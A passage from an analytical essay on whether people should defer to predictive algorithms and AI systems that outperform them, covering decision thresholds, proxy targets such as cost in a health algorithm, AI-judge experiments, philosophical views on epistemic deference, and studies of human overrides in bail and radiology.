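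A court with more accurate predictions can therefore make worse decisions. Suppose a thousand defendants each have a 30 percent risk of missing their hearing, in a place where people think jailing someone who would have come is as bad as releasing someone who doesn't. The right threshold for jailing is then 50 percent. One court estimates the risk correctly but uses a 20 percent threshold, so it jails all of them, including 700 who would have come. Another court wrongly estimates the risk at 45 percent but uses the right threshold, so it releases all of them, and 300 miss their hearings.

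Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, found no consensus on how to weigh the two kinds of mistake for most such systems. Institutions often set the threshold without weighing them. A programme with 50 places, for example, may simply take the 50 people with the highest scores. Many courts use a chart to convert scores on the PSA, the risk tool from the Utah trial, into recommendations, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, it is unclear how the chart's thresholds were chosen. Wang and colleagues add that in some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool. The same score therefore means a much lower risk in those places, and courts there jail too many people.

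The formula also assumes that jail always prevents a missed hearing. That is nearly true, but most of the ways courts, hospitals and schools try to help people are less reliable.

### What acting would change

A doctor has one course of treatment and two patients. The first has a 60 percent risk of a heart attack, which the treatment can't reduce. The second has a 20 percent risk, which the treatment would cut to 10 percent. If the doctor ranks patients by risk, she treats the wrong one, and a more accurate risk score would only make her more confident in the mistake. She needs to know how much the treatment would lower each patient's risk.

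Sometimes a prediction is enough to make a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* repeats an example from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because he already knows what an umbrella does. Kleinberg and colleagues thought many policy problems were like this, but Wang and colleagues say they have not come across one. *Bridging* takes a middle position, suggesting that prediction might be enough for a Los Angeles programme that offers cash to people at risk of losing their homes, provided that the money nearly always keeps them housed.

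Predicting which students won't apply for financial aid doesn't show which students a reminder would help. In an experiment with more than 53,000 students, the City University of New York sent extra texts and emails to a randomly chosen group. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, report that in 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent. They estimate that reminding only the students least likely to apply, as a college with limited reminders might well do, would work very poorly. The best policy gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying, and reminding half of the students this way would achieve about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone. The reminders did less for students who were no longer enrolled, probably because a text message is unlikely to bring them back, even though a college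 can predict with great confidence that they won't apply.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a similar result from an American programme that required some unemployed people to attend training and job services. Officials selected those likely to stay on benefits longest. In a 2003 study, Black and colleagues predicted how long people would stay on benefits more accurately than other states did, but found that their predictions had little to do with how much the services helped.

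Old records can also mislead people about whom to help. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned that hospital patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. The pattern was real, but it existed because they were more likely to go to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had given these patients less care because their predicted risk was low, it would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

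Defenders of risk scores can reply that effects are much harder to estimate than risks, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) partly supports them, finding that helping the people at highest risk usually does more good than choosing at random, and that real data are often too limited to show who would benefit most. But in simulations with better estimates of benefit, choosing people by benefit did more good than choosing them by risk, unless policymakers cared extremely strongly about helping high-risk people, however little the help achieved.

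A housing office might give its only vacant flat to the most desperate applicant, even if another would benefit more. That choice is reasonable, but it depends on what the office thinks housing is for, which more accurate risk scores would not settle.

### Who chooses what to predict

A system may also be designed to predict the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The care was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost was a convenient proxy, or measurable stand-in, for those needs because insurance claims record it and sick people usually cost more.

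The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because of barriers to care, so they had to be sicker to receive the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap in health would raise the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

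They then trained three new algorithms on the same data to predict different outcomes: total costs, avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. Each algorithm was best at identifying the patients who ranked highest on the outcome it was trained to predict, and fairly good at the other two tasks. But Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. The hospital could not have chosen among these algorithms by comparing their accuracy alone, because it would first have had to decide which outcome to measure accuracy on.

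The manufacturer confirmed the bias on 3.7 million of its own patient records. When it worked with the researchers to change the score to predict a combination of health and costs, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84 percent. This counts in the algorithm's favour, because its target is easier to change than the habits of thousands of doctors. Doctors who used the original scores to help choose patients had corrected only a small part of the bias. But people had to notice the problem by asking what the programme was for. The new version also still relied on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, which may be as wrong for nursing care as it was for financial aid reminders.

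Wang and colleagues argue that such problems are general. They examined eight important systems and found at least some evidence of a poor proxy in every one. COMPAS, for instance, predicts arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. They also list a child welfare tool that uses foster care placement or repeated referrals as a proxy for maltreatment. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developers can show otherwise.

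Their case is strongest against developers who advertise an accuracy figure without explaining what it measures. It is weaker against such systems in general, because they picked the eight for their importance rather than at random, and much of the evidence for particular flaws is partial or circumstantial. They also say that technical changes can't remove the flaws. They are right that any measurable target will differ somewhat from what people care about, but an 84 percent reduction shows that the difference can be made much smaller. Human decision-makers need proxies too. A judge who reads a criminal record sees arrests and convictions rather than the crimes themselves.

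### When people dispute the right answer

Everyone could at least agree that the extra care was for sick people. Two experiments with judges show what happens when people don't agree on the right answer.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The appeal came from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Versions of it differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and in whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent, the earlier decisions that guide later courts. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, while sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, but the professional judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent.

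Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), was about choice of law, the question of which place's law applies when a dispute involves more than one. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while 61 judges did so 52 percent of the time.

The obvious interpretation is that the judges made mistakes. A defendant's likeable manner shouldn't affect a judge's view of whether the lower court was right, just as a tidy mugshot shouldn't affect whether a defendant is released. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, says that some judges in the choice-of-law experiment got facts or law wrong.

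Posner and Saran, however, write in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength," because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. They also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, since it decided much as students do and few people think students make better judges.

That argument assumes that experience on the bench teaches judges when sympathy should count. It may not, because judges rarely get clear feedback on whether a lenient ruling was right, and Kahneman and Klein make such feedback a condition for trusting an expert's intuition. The students might simply have been following the law more carefully.

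Wisdom is also harder to see in the choice-of-law results. People who sign a contract or drive across a state border benefit from knowing which law will apply, and the judges' rulings were inconsistent. If two judges read the same facts and only one sees a reason to depart from the rule, at least one of them is probably mistaken. Still, the 52 percent figure does not distinguish judges who misread the rule from judges who deliberately bent it. Asking the judges for their reasons might not help much, since Posner says the public justification for a ruling often differs from how the judge reached it.

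GPT-5's perfect score shows that it followed the rule. Whether it decided better than the judges depends on whether a judge should ever depart from the rule, which is disputed.

### Building the values in

A defender of the third premise can accept all of this and propose that people state their values and let the machine apply them. A legislature could declare that one missed hearing is as bad as four needless jailings. A hospital could predict illness instead of cost and run trials to learn who benefits from its programmes. The Denver city council chose its new bullet in a similar way.

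The proposal has an advantage over current practice. Every judge who jails people because of risk has some threshold, but she may never have put it into words, and the judge in the next courtroom may have a different one. A ratio stated in law would be the same for every defendant, and voters could object to it.

It also narrows the third premise to a more plausible claim. If a person and a machine have the same aims, the same available actions and equally good information about what each action does, the one that predicts better will usually decide better. But people have to supply the aims, and that is often the hardest part of the decision.

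A single ratio, for example, treats every needless jailing as equally harmful. One man jailed for two weeks may lose little more than that time, while another loses his job and a single mother loses custody of her children. Lawmakers could set a different figure for each situation, but only for the situations they thought of in advance, and a judge may have the strongest reason to depart from a rule in a case they did not foresee.

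Some aims also conflict even when people state them clearly. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that when two groups offend at different rates, an imperfect score can't both mean the same thing in each group and wrongly flag the same share of people in each who would not have offended. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 60 percent of defendants with a high score would offend, as would 10 percent of those with a low score. In the first neighbourhood, 60 of every 100 defendants have a high score, and in the second only 20 do. If the court jails everyone with a high score, it jails 24 of the 60 defendants in the first neighbourhood who would not have offended, but only 8 of the 80 in the second. A human judge faces the same conflict, so it is no reason to prefer her, but someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

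Developers could avoid writing the values down by having a machine learn them from people's choices, as Kahneman suggested. Posner and Saran tried the simpler method of prompting GPT-4o to act more like the human judges, but it failed. This is weak evidence against Kahneman's idea, because GPT-4o is an old model and training on thousands of rulings might work where prompting did not. But a machine trained on those rulings would learn the judges' bias towards likeable defendants along with their mercy towards deserving ones. To keep only the mercy, its developers would have to identify which rulings were merciful and which were biased, and the judges themselves might disagree.

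## When a person should defer to a better judge

Suppose a hospital and its doctors agree on what a good outcome is, and a machine judges better than the doctors. According to the fourth premise of the outperformance argument, they should then defer to it. Philosophers have long argued about deference to human experts, mainly about what a person should do with her own opinion once she knows the expert's.

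Take a doctor who has to say whether each of 100 patients has an infection. Half of them do. The machine is right about 90 percent of patients and the doctor about 70 percent, whether or not the patient is infected. Their errors are independent, so the machine's mistakes are no more likely to fall on the patients she gets wrong. On average, the results look like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
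|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 patients | 27 patients |
| Machine wrong | 7 patients | 3 patients |

The doctor and the machine disagree about 34 patients, and the machine is right about 27 of them.

### The case for setting your own opinion aside

If the doctor always follows the machine, she is right about 90 patients. If she sticks with her own view in half of the disagreements, with no way of telling which half to choose, she is right about only 80. This is the track-record argument for preemption, which comes from Joseph Raz. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) quotes Raz's conclusion that a person can match a better judge's accuracy only by letting its verdict replace her own.

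Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the same view about belief. She holds that if I conscientiously judge I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, that person's belief should replace my other reasons. I still have those reasons, but I no longer weigh them. According to Lackey, Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green on about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only about 62 percent of the time.

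Whenever one judge has the better record on a set of yes-or-no questions, that judge is right in most of the disagreements, whether or not the two judges' errors are independent. If the doctor's 30 errors and the machine's 10 were all on different patients, they would disagree on 40 patients, and the machine would be right on 30 of them. If the doctor also erred on all 10 patients the machine got wrong, they would disagree only on her other 20 errors, and the machine would be right on all of those.

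Whether a person should defer also depends on how much better the other judge is. Jäger (2022) says in *Epistemic Authority* that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80 percent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the better judge would be right in only 53 percent of their disagreements. In about half of the older comparisons between clinicians and formulas, the two were about equally accurate, so those results give a clinician little reason to drop her own view.

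### Keeping your own evidence in play

Lackey, Jäger and Katherine Dormandy all reject preemption as a general rule. On the total-evidence view, a person should weigh an expert's verdict with everything else they know, even if the verdict usually outweighs the rest. Lackey points out that someone who always gave the expert's verdict enough weight to outweigh everything else would do exactly as well as someone who preempted. The expert's track record therefore supports following the expert, but it doesn't show that a person should stop weighing their other reasons.

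Her other objection is that a person can do better than always deferring. Suppose the doctor follows the machine except when its answer seems plainly wrong. If she overrules it on four patients and is right about three, she makes 92 correct diagnoses instead of 90. Raz assumes that this can't happen, since he stipulates that "there is no other relevant information available." Most of the disagreement between the two camps is about how often that assumption is true.

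Defenders of preemption account for absurd advice. Lackey discusses Zagzebski's example of a physician who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski answers that you trust your belief about the pills more than your belief that the physician is a good guide, so the physician loses her authority. Lackey replies that you can reach this conclusion only by weighing the advice against what you already know. She seems to be right, because a patient who had really stopped weighing her own evidence could not notice that anything was wrong.

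Another defence is that a person who can reliably spot an expert's mistakes is the better judge of those cases, so the expert was never her authority on them. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann give the example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear night and sees no comet. Constantin and Grundmann say the question is then no longer in the astronomer's domain, because looking is at least as good a method as his. Jäger objects that it would be odd for the astronomer to lose his authority even if she saw the comet, as their view implies. But everyone in this dispute agrees that she should believe what she sees.

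The total-evidence view has a more practical advantage, which is that the doctor's opinion affects how sure she should be even when it doesn't change her best guess. Suppose the machine's answer for a patient is "infected" and hers is "not infected." If the patient is infected, the chance of getting this pair of answers is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. If he isn't, it is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. Since infection was as likely as not to begin with, the chance that he is infected is

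0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79

If both answers had been "infected," the chance would have been 95 percent. A doctor who ignores her own opinion would estimate 90 percent in both cases. Suppose the treatment is dangerous enough that she wants to be 85 percent sure before giving it. If she uses her opinion, she treats the patients on whom they agree and orders another test for the others, but if she ignores it, she treats them all.

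In a related criticism, Arnon Keren pointed out that someone who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that a person does best by believing when the expert believes and suspending judgement when the expert does. That works if the expert already knows everything that should cause doubt. But in the example, the doctor's disagreement is itself a reason for doubt, and the machine doesn't have that information.

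### What the better judge has already counted

The doctor's opinion is worth adding only if it contains something new. If she formed it from the same temperature and blood results the machine used, she may count that evidence twice. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of preemption on these grounds. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually also gets a reason to think the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than she did. She should then stop relying on that evidence directly.

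A person often can't tell whether an expert has considered her reasons. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, said "Nonsense!", told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor may have seen at once what was wrong with the calculation, or he may never have thought about whatever had worried his student.

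A simple formula is easier to deal with than the instructor, because anyone can see which facts it uses. A judge who receives a PSA score knows that it reflects only the defendant's age and criminal history. She should give little further weight to his earlier convictions, since the score already counts them, but she knows it doesn't reflect what his employer has just told the court. With a language model that has read the whole file, she is closer to Bocheński's position, because she knows that the employer's letter was in the file but not whether it affected the answer.

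### When you know something special

So far the doctor has been right 70 percent of the time, which is her average over all patients. Suppose the next patient has a rare disease that she has treated for twenty years, and that she is right about infections in such patients 95 percent of the time. The machine is still right 90 percent of the time. Its answer is again "infected" and hers is again "not infected." The calculation becomes

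(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

The chance of infection falls from 79 to 32 percent, so the doctor should now trust her own answer. The chance is lower still if the machine was trained on few patients with this disease and does worse on them. The machine's better average record doesn't settle a case where the doctor has special knowledge.

Paul Meehl, who helped show that formulas outperform clinicians, gave the classic example of when a person should overrule one. A formula predicts that a certain professor will very likely go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the prediction. Too few people in the past records had a broken leg for the formula to account for its effect, but anyone can tell without statistics that it will probably keep him at home.

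Meehl also warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions see broken legs too often, such as in a patient's tone of voice or an unusual childhood. Suppose that 2 of the doctor's 100 patients have a "broken leg" that makes the machine wrong, and that she spots both. She also thinks 10 other patients have one, but the machine was right about 9 of them. By reversing all 12 answers, she corrects 3 errors and creates 9. She ends up with 84 correct diagnoses, six fewer than if she had never overruled the machine.

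If both kinds of error are equally bad, a person should make an exception only when she would be right in more than half of the cases where she makes one. The 95 percent has to come from the doctor's record with such patients, not from her feeling of certainty, which Kahneman and Klein warned against relying on. Few doctors have a written record of how often they were right about a particular kind of patient, so most can only guess.

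### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to machines. He thinks some AI systems are artificial epistemic authorities, meaning that they play much the same role for a user as a human expert does. Under a definition he borrows from Jäger, the user must correctly believe that the authority is able and prepared to help her reach her aims, such as finding the truth, because it is much better placed to judge in some area. Some philosophers would object that a machine has no beliefs and doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. Lange answers that machines already play the role so clearly that a definition requiring beliefs must be mistaken.

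Much of the disagreement is about the word "authority." Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, uses the word more strictly. He argues that someone who copies her neighbour's gardening doesn't treat him as an authority, because he hasn't told her to do anything. A driver who wants to reach the station has the same reason to follow the directions whether Zagzebski or McMyler is right. The definition matters more when someone claims that a machine has practical authority, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

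Lange then considers what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. He thinks three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine.

Authorities overlook things. A user who can't see how a system works but knows it has an excellent record may assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. She may then defer to it more completely than she would to a human expert, whose mistakes are easier to notice.

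People can also get stuck with bad authorities. Lackey's example is someone who grew up among white supremacists and judges whom to trust by the beliefs they taught her. Jäger replies that racists aren't in a better position to know anything, so on his definition they were never authorities, but he admits that this doesn't help people who have trusted the wrong people. Lange adds that AI systems may also select what a person reads, making her less likely to find a reason to doubt them, and that they don't show the usual signs of trouble, such as hesitation.

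His remaining objection is that a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained output has a conclusion but no grounds for it that she understands, whereas a human expert can usually give some account of her reasons. Lackey makes a similar point about people who lose faith in an authority and then find that they never collected any evidence of their own.

These problems are more serious for some systems than for others. Anyone can read the weights in Dawes's formulas. The worry about what people read applies much more to a chatbot or a news feed than to a program that examines blood samples. Many language models now produce written reasoning and expressions of doubt, so Lange's claim that AI systems never hesitate is out of date. This may not help users much, because the confidence expressed in a model's answer can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, as it was in Ferrara's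 domino puzzles. The loss of grounds matters most for doctors in training. A patient who defers about his own diagnosis probably had few medical grounds to begin with.

Lange's own proposal is a total-evidence view with a default. The user should defer to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
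- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

He argues that this keeps experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for these conditions. Somebody also has to notice when the machine can't handle a case, which gives hospitals and courts a reason for human oversight apart from accountability or rights. He thinks few current systems would meet his standard for an authority, though some carefully tested programs for reading medical images come close.

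The conditions may let users overrule too easily. The one about disagreement is strict, since the doctor who is right 70 percent of the time isn't comparably reliable and so can't cite her own opinion. The one about errors is looser, because almost any system makes some recurring mistakes if people look hard enough. It needs to specify how bad the mistakes must be. The last condition is the loosest. A bail judge who sees the defendant nearly always has a reason that wasn't included in the score, such as his tidy appearance. Lange requires that the system didn't take the reason into account, but not that the reason is a good one. A judge could therefore refuse to defer in every case and believe that she was following his rule.

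In Lange's defence, a judge who doesn't defer to the score need not overrule it. She weighs it with the other evidence, and it still counts for a lot. If she weighs well, she will see that a clean shirt hardly changes the risk. But the track-record argument concerns people who don't weigh well, and Meehl's warning suggests there are many of them.

A court could tighten the last condition by requiring the judge to name the fact she is relying on and to have some evidence that facts of that kind usually change the outcome. A broken leg would meet this requirement, but a tidy appearance would not. Lange also suggests giving the system the new fact and asking again. This is the best option when it works, because the system can then weigh the fact against everything else it has. A language model can take in a new paragraph about the defendant's job, but the PSA has no input for that information.

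With its last condition tightened, Lange's rule is close to the limited preemption that Constantin and Grundmann defend. Under either, the doctor should follow the machine on evidence it has already read and speak up about evidence it hasn't. In that form, the fourth premise is plausible as long as the machine has a clearly better record on cases like the one at hand. The unqualified premise, that people should defer to whatever decides better on average, is false, as the case of the patient with the rare disease shows.

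### Moral questions

A judge can check flight-risk scores against which defendants returned to court. Suppose she instead asks an AI system a moral question, such as whether it would be wrong to jail a single mother to prevent one missed hearing, and adopts the answer without understanding why it is right. Many philosophers find such deference troubling even if the adviser is reliable, although they see nothing wrong with taking a stranger's word about the time of a train.

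Alison Hills thinks that a person who defers on a moral question lacks understanding. If she takes someone's word that an act is wrong, she may come to know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or tell what would change if the facts were different. A judge who deferred in one case would have to ask again when the next defendant was a man who looks after his disabled brother. Zagzebski agrees that nobody can acquire moral understanding through testimony alone, but she argues that a person can be justified in taking a moral belief on authority, just as with any other belief.

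In a passage that Lackey quotes, Sarah McGrath says that we can identify experts most easily when we have an independent check on who gets things right, and that we have no such check for moral expertise. People can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window the next day, but nothing that happens after the hearing will show whether it was wrong to jail the mother. The track-record argument therefore doesn't apply here, because no one can establish a track record.

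Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, argues that people who suspect their judgement is biased can fix the problem by taking advice but not by thinking harder, since the bias may affect that thinking too. Lackey imagines that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. She grants that she would do better to take the colleague's word than to combine it with her own unreliable beliefs, but she argues that even an expert's word is only evidence. Jones and Schroeter (2014) also think people can properly take moral reasons from others. They say the debate has overlooked how members of a moral community deliberate and decide together. Their defence fits a colleague better than a machine, which may not belong to any such community.

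The example of Lackey's colleague also suggests that a person can partly check a judge by seeing whether the judge's explanations still seem right later. Perhaps several remarks seemed harmless to Lackey until the colleague explained what was wrong with them, and she still agrees with the explanations years later. A similar check might work for an AI adviser, but it would rely on the user's own sense of which explanations are good. That sense may be unreliable, since people in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at spotting invented claims.

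The same problem affects Lackey's alternative for fields where experts disagree. She proposes that we treat experts as advisers and judge them partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, as we might judge a hospital ethics consultant. This is sensible advice for choosing among people, but language models write clearly and seem attentive on almost any subject, whether or not they are right, so these qualities are much weaker evidence that a machine is a good adviser.

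In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a professional philosopher. This suggests that many people would be willing to take moral advice from a machine, but it can't show that the advice was better, because the study measured quality only by readers' opinions.

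Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an artificial moral adviser that avoids some of these difficulties. The user would tell it which moral principles she accepts, and it would gather the relevant facts and advise her on which actions fit those principles. She would defer to it about the facts and what her principles imply, which other people could at least partly check, but she would not have to defer about the principles themselves.

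Such an adviser might help a bail judge by showing her that she treated the loss of a job as a serious harm in six of her last ten rulings and ignored it in the other four. But it could not use her own principles to identify which rulings were mistakes unless those principles already specified how much a job should count.

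## What happens when people can overrule the machine

Courts and hospitals that use predictive systems usually let a judge or doctor overrule the machine's recommendation. This compromise is attractive because the person and the machine can catch each other's mistakes. The machine diagnosed 90 patients in 100 correctly and the doctor diagnosed 70, but there were only 3 patients they both got wrong. If the doctor could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed, together they would diagnose 97 patients correctly.

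### Whether people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured how well people and an AI system did alone and together. To compare tasks with different scoring, it used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are.

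On average, people did better with an AI system's help than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

This average combines opposite results. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI system when the person was better than the system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). The outperformance argument is about tasks where the system is better, and those are the tasks where the compromise does worst.

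Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent. In identifying birds, the system was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, 100 cases of each kind would divide roughly like this:

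| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 59 |
| Only the AI system right | 33 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 5 |
| *Actual result together* | *69* | *90* |

To get 90 of every 100 birds right, people must have chosen correctly in about 31 of the 36 cases where either the person or the AI system was right, but not both. On the hotel reviews, they chose correctly in about 29 of 48 such cases. If they had always followed the AI system, they would have been right in 33.

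Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging which of them is right when the system disagrees with her, so letting her overrule it mostly gives her a chance to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested older systems than those now in use. Their results varied widely, and many participants were students or online workers. The losses came mainly from tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a bail judge does. In tasks such as writing text or making images, people and AI together seemed to do slightly better than either alone, but there were too few of these results to be sure.

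### Whether people could learn to use the advice

The participants may have done badly because they had no chance to learn when the machine was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and it never told participants the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the answer after each case.

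In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. The difference between having feedback and not having it was larger when the AI system explained its answers. The estimate was then positive with feedback (g = 0.3) but clearly negative without it (g = −0.31). Explanations may make advice more persuasive without making people better at judging it, unless they can find out how often the explained answers are right.

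None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else might account for the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. If feedback does explain the difference, human review should work better in a clinic where a biopsy soon settles the diagnosis than in a bail court, where judges get no such feedback on the people they jail.

### How bail judges use their overrides

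*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 real cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020, in which 62 judges had the final say over an algorithm's recommendations. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, not because she has misjudged the risk. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how often the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. The court assigned cases almost at random, so the researchers could use results from judges who released nearly everyone to estimate the risk of people whom stricter judges had jailed.

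On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of such misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The second figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the city had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the defendants in jail were less risky on average than those the judges released, but it could easily be off by a percentage point.

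The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar files. They were no more experienced, but they were less likely to have been police officers. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

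These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questions the defendant might have better reasons to overrule the algorithm. But the results are strong evidence against assuming that professional experience makes overrides useful. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees.

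### Trusting the machine too little or too much

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid a machine even though it does better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in a 2015 paper about people who reject algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The opposite error, automation bias, is giving a machine's output too much weight compared with one's own evidence.

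If a hospital urges its doctors to trust the machine more in general, they will reject less of its good advice but also accept more of its mistakes. To reduce both errors, the doctors need to know which advice to trust.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined how 227 professional radiologists combined an AI system's predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the system did not use.

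The radiologists moved towards the system's predictions, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues described this with a formula, which in terms of odds is roughly

new odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI evidence)^b

Someone who combines separate pieces of evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 both to their own assessment (d) and to the system's prediction (b). Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the system's prediction is new evidence that should multiply those odds by 9. She should arrive at 9 to 4, or 69 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimated d at 0.88 and b at 0.26, which would take her only to about 34 percent. They call this underweighting of the system's prediction "automation neglect".

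The radiologists became less accurate when the system was unsure, apparently because they counted the same evidence twice. They treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Merely underweighting the prediction would have wasted some good evidence but shouldn't have made them less accurate. When the system put the chance of disease between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their own estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. This loss of accuracy roughly cancelled what they gained when the system was confident that nothing was wrong.

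The study is limited because the system dates from 2019 and the radiologists received only brief training with it. Follow-up work that Agarwal and colleagues cite also complicates Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation. Radiologists' accuracy without help did not reliably predict how much they gained from the system, but those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

Advice can also influence people by changing the consequences they face for a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. A judge may find it easier to release a defendant when she can point to the recommendation if he commits another crime. That may lead to good decisions, but her agreement is then not an independent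 check on the machine.

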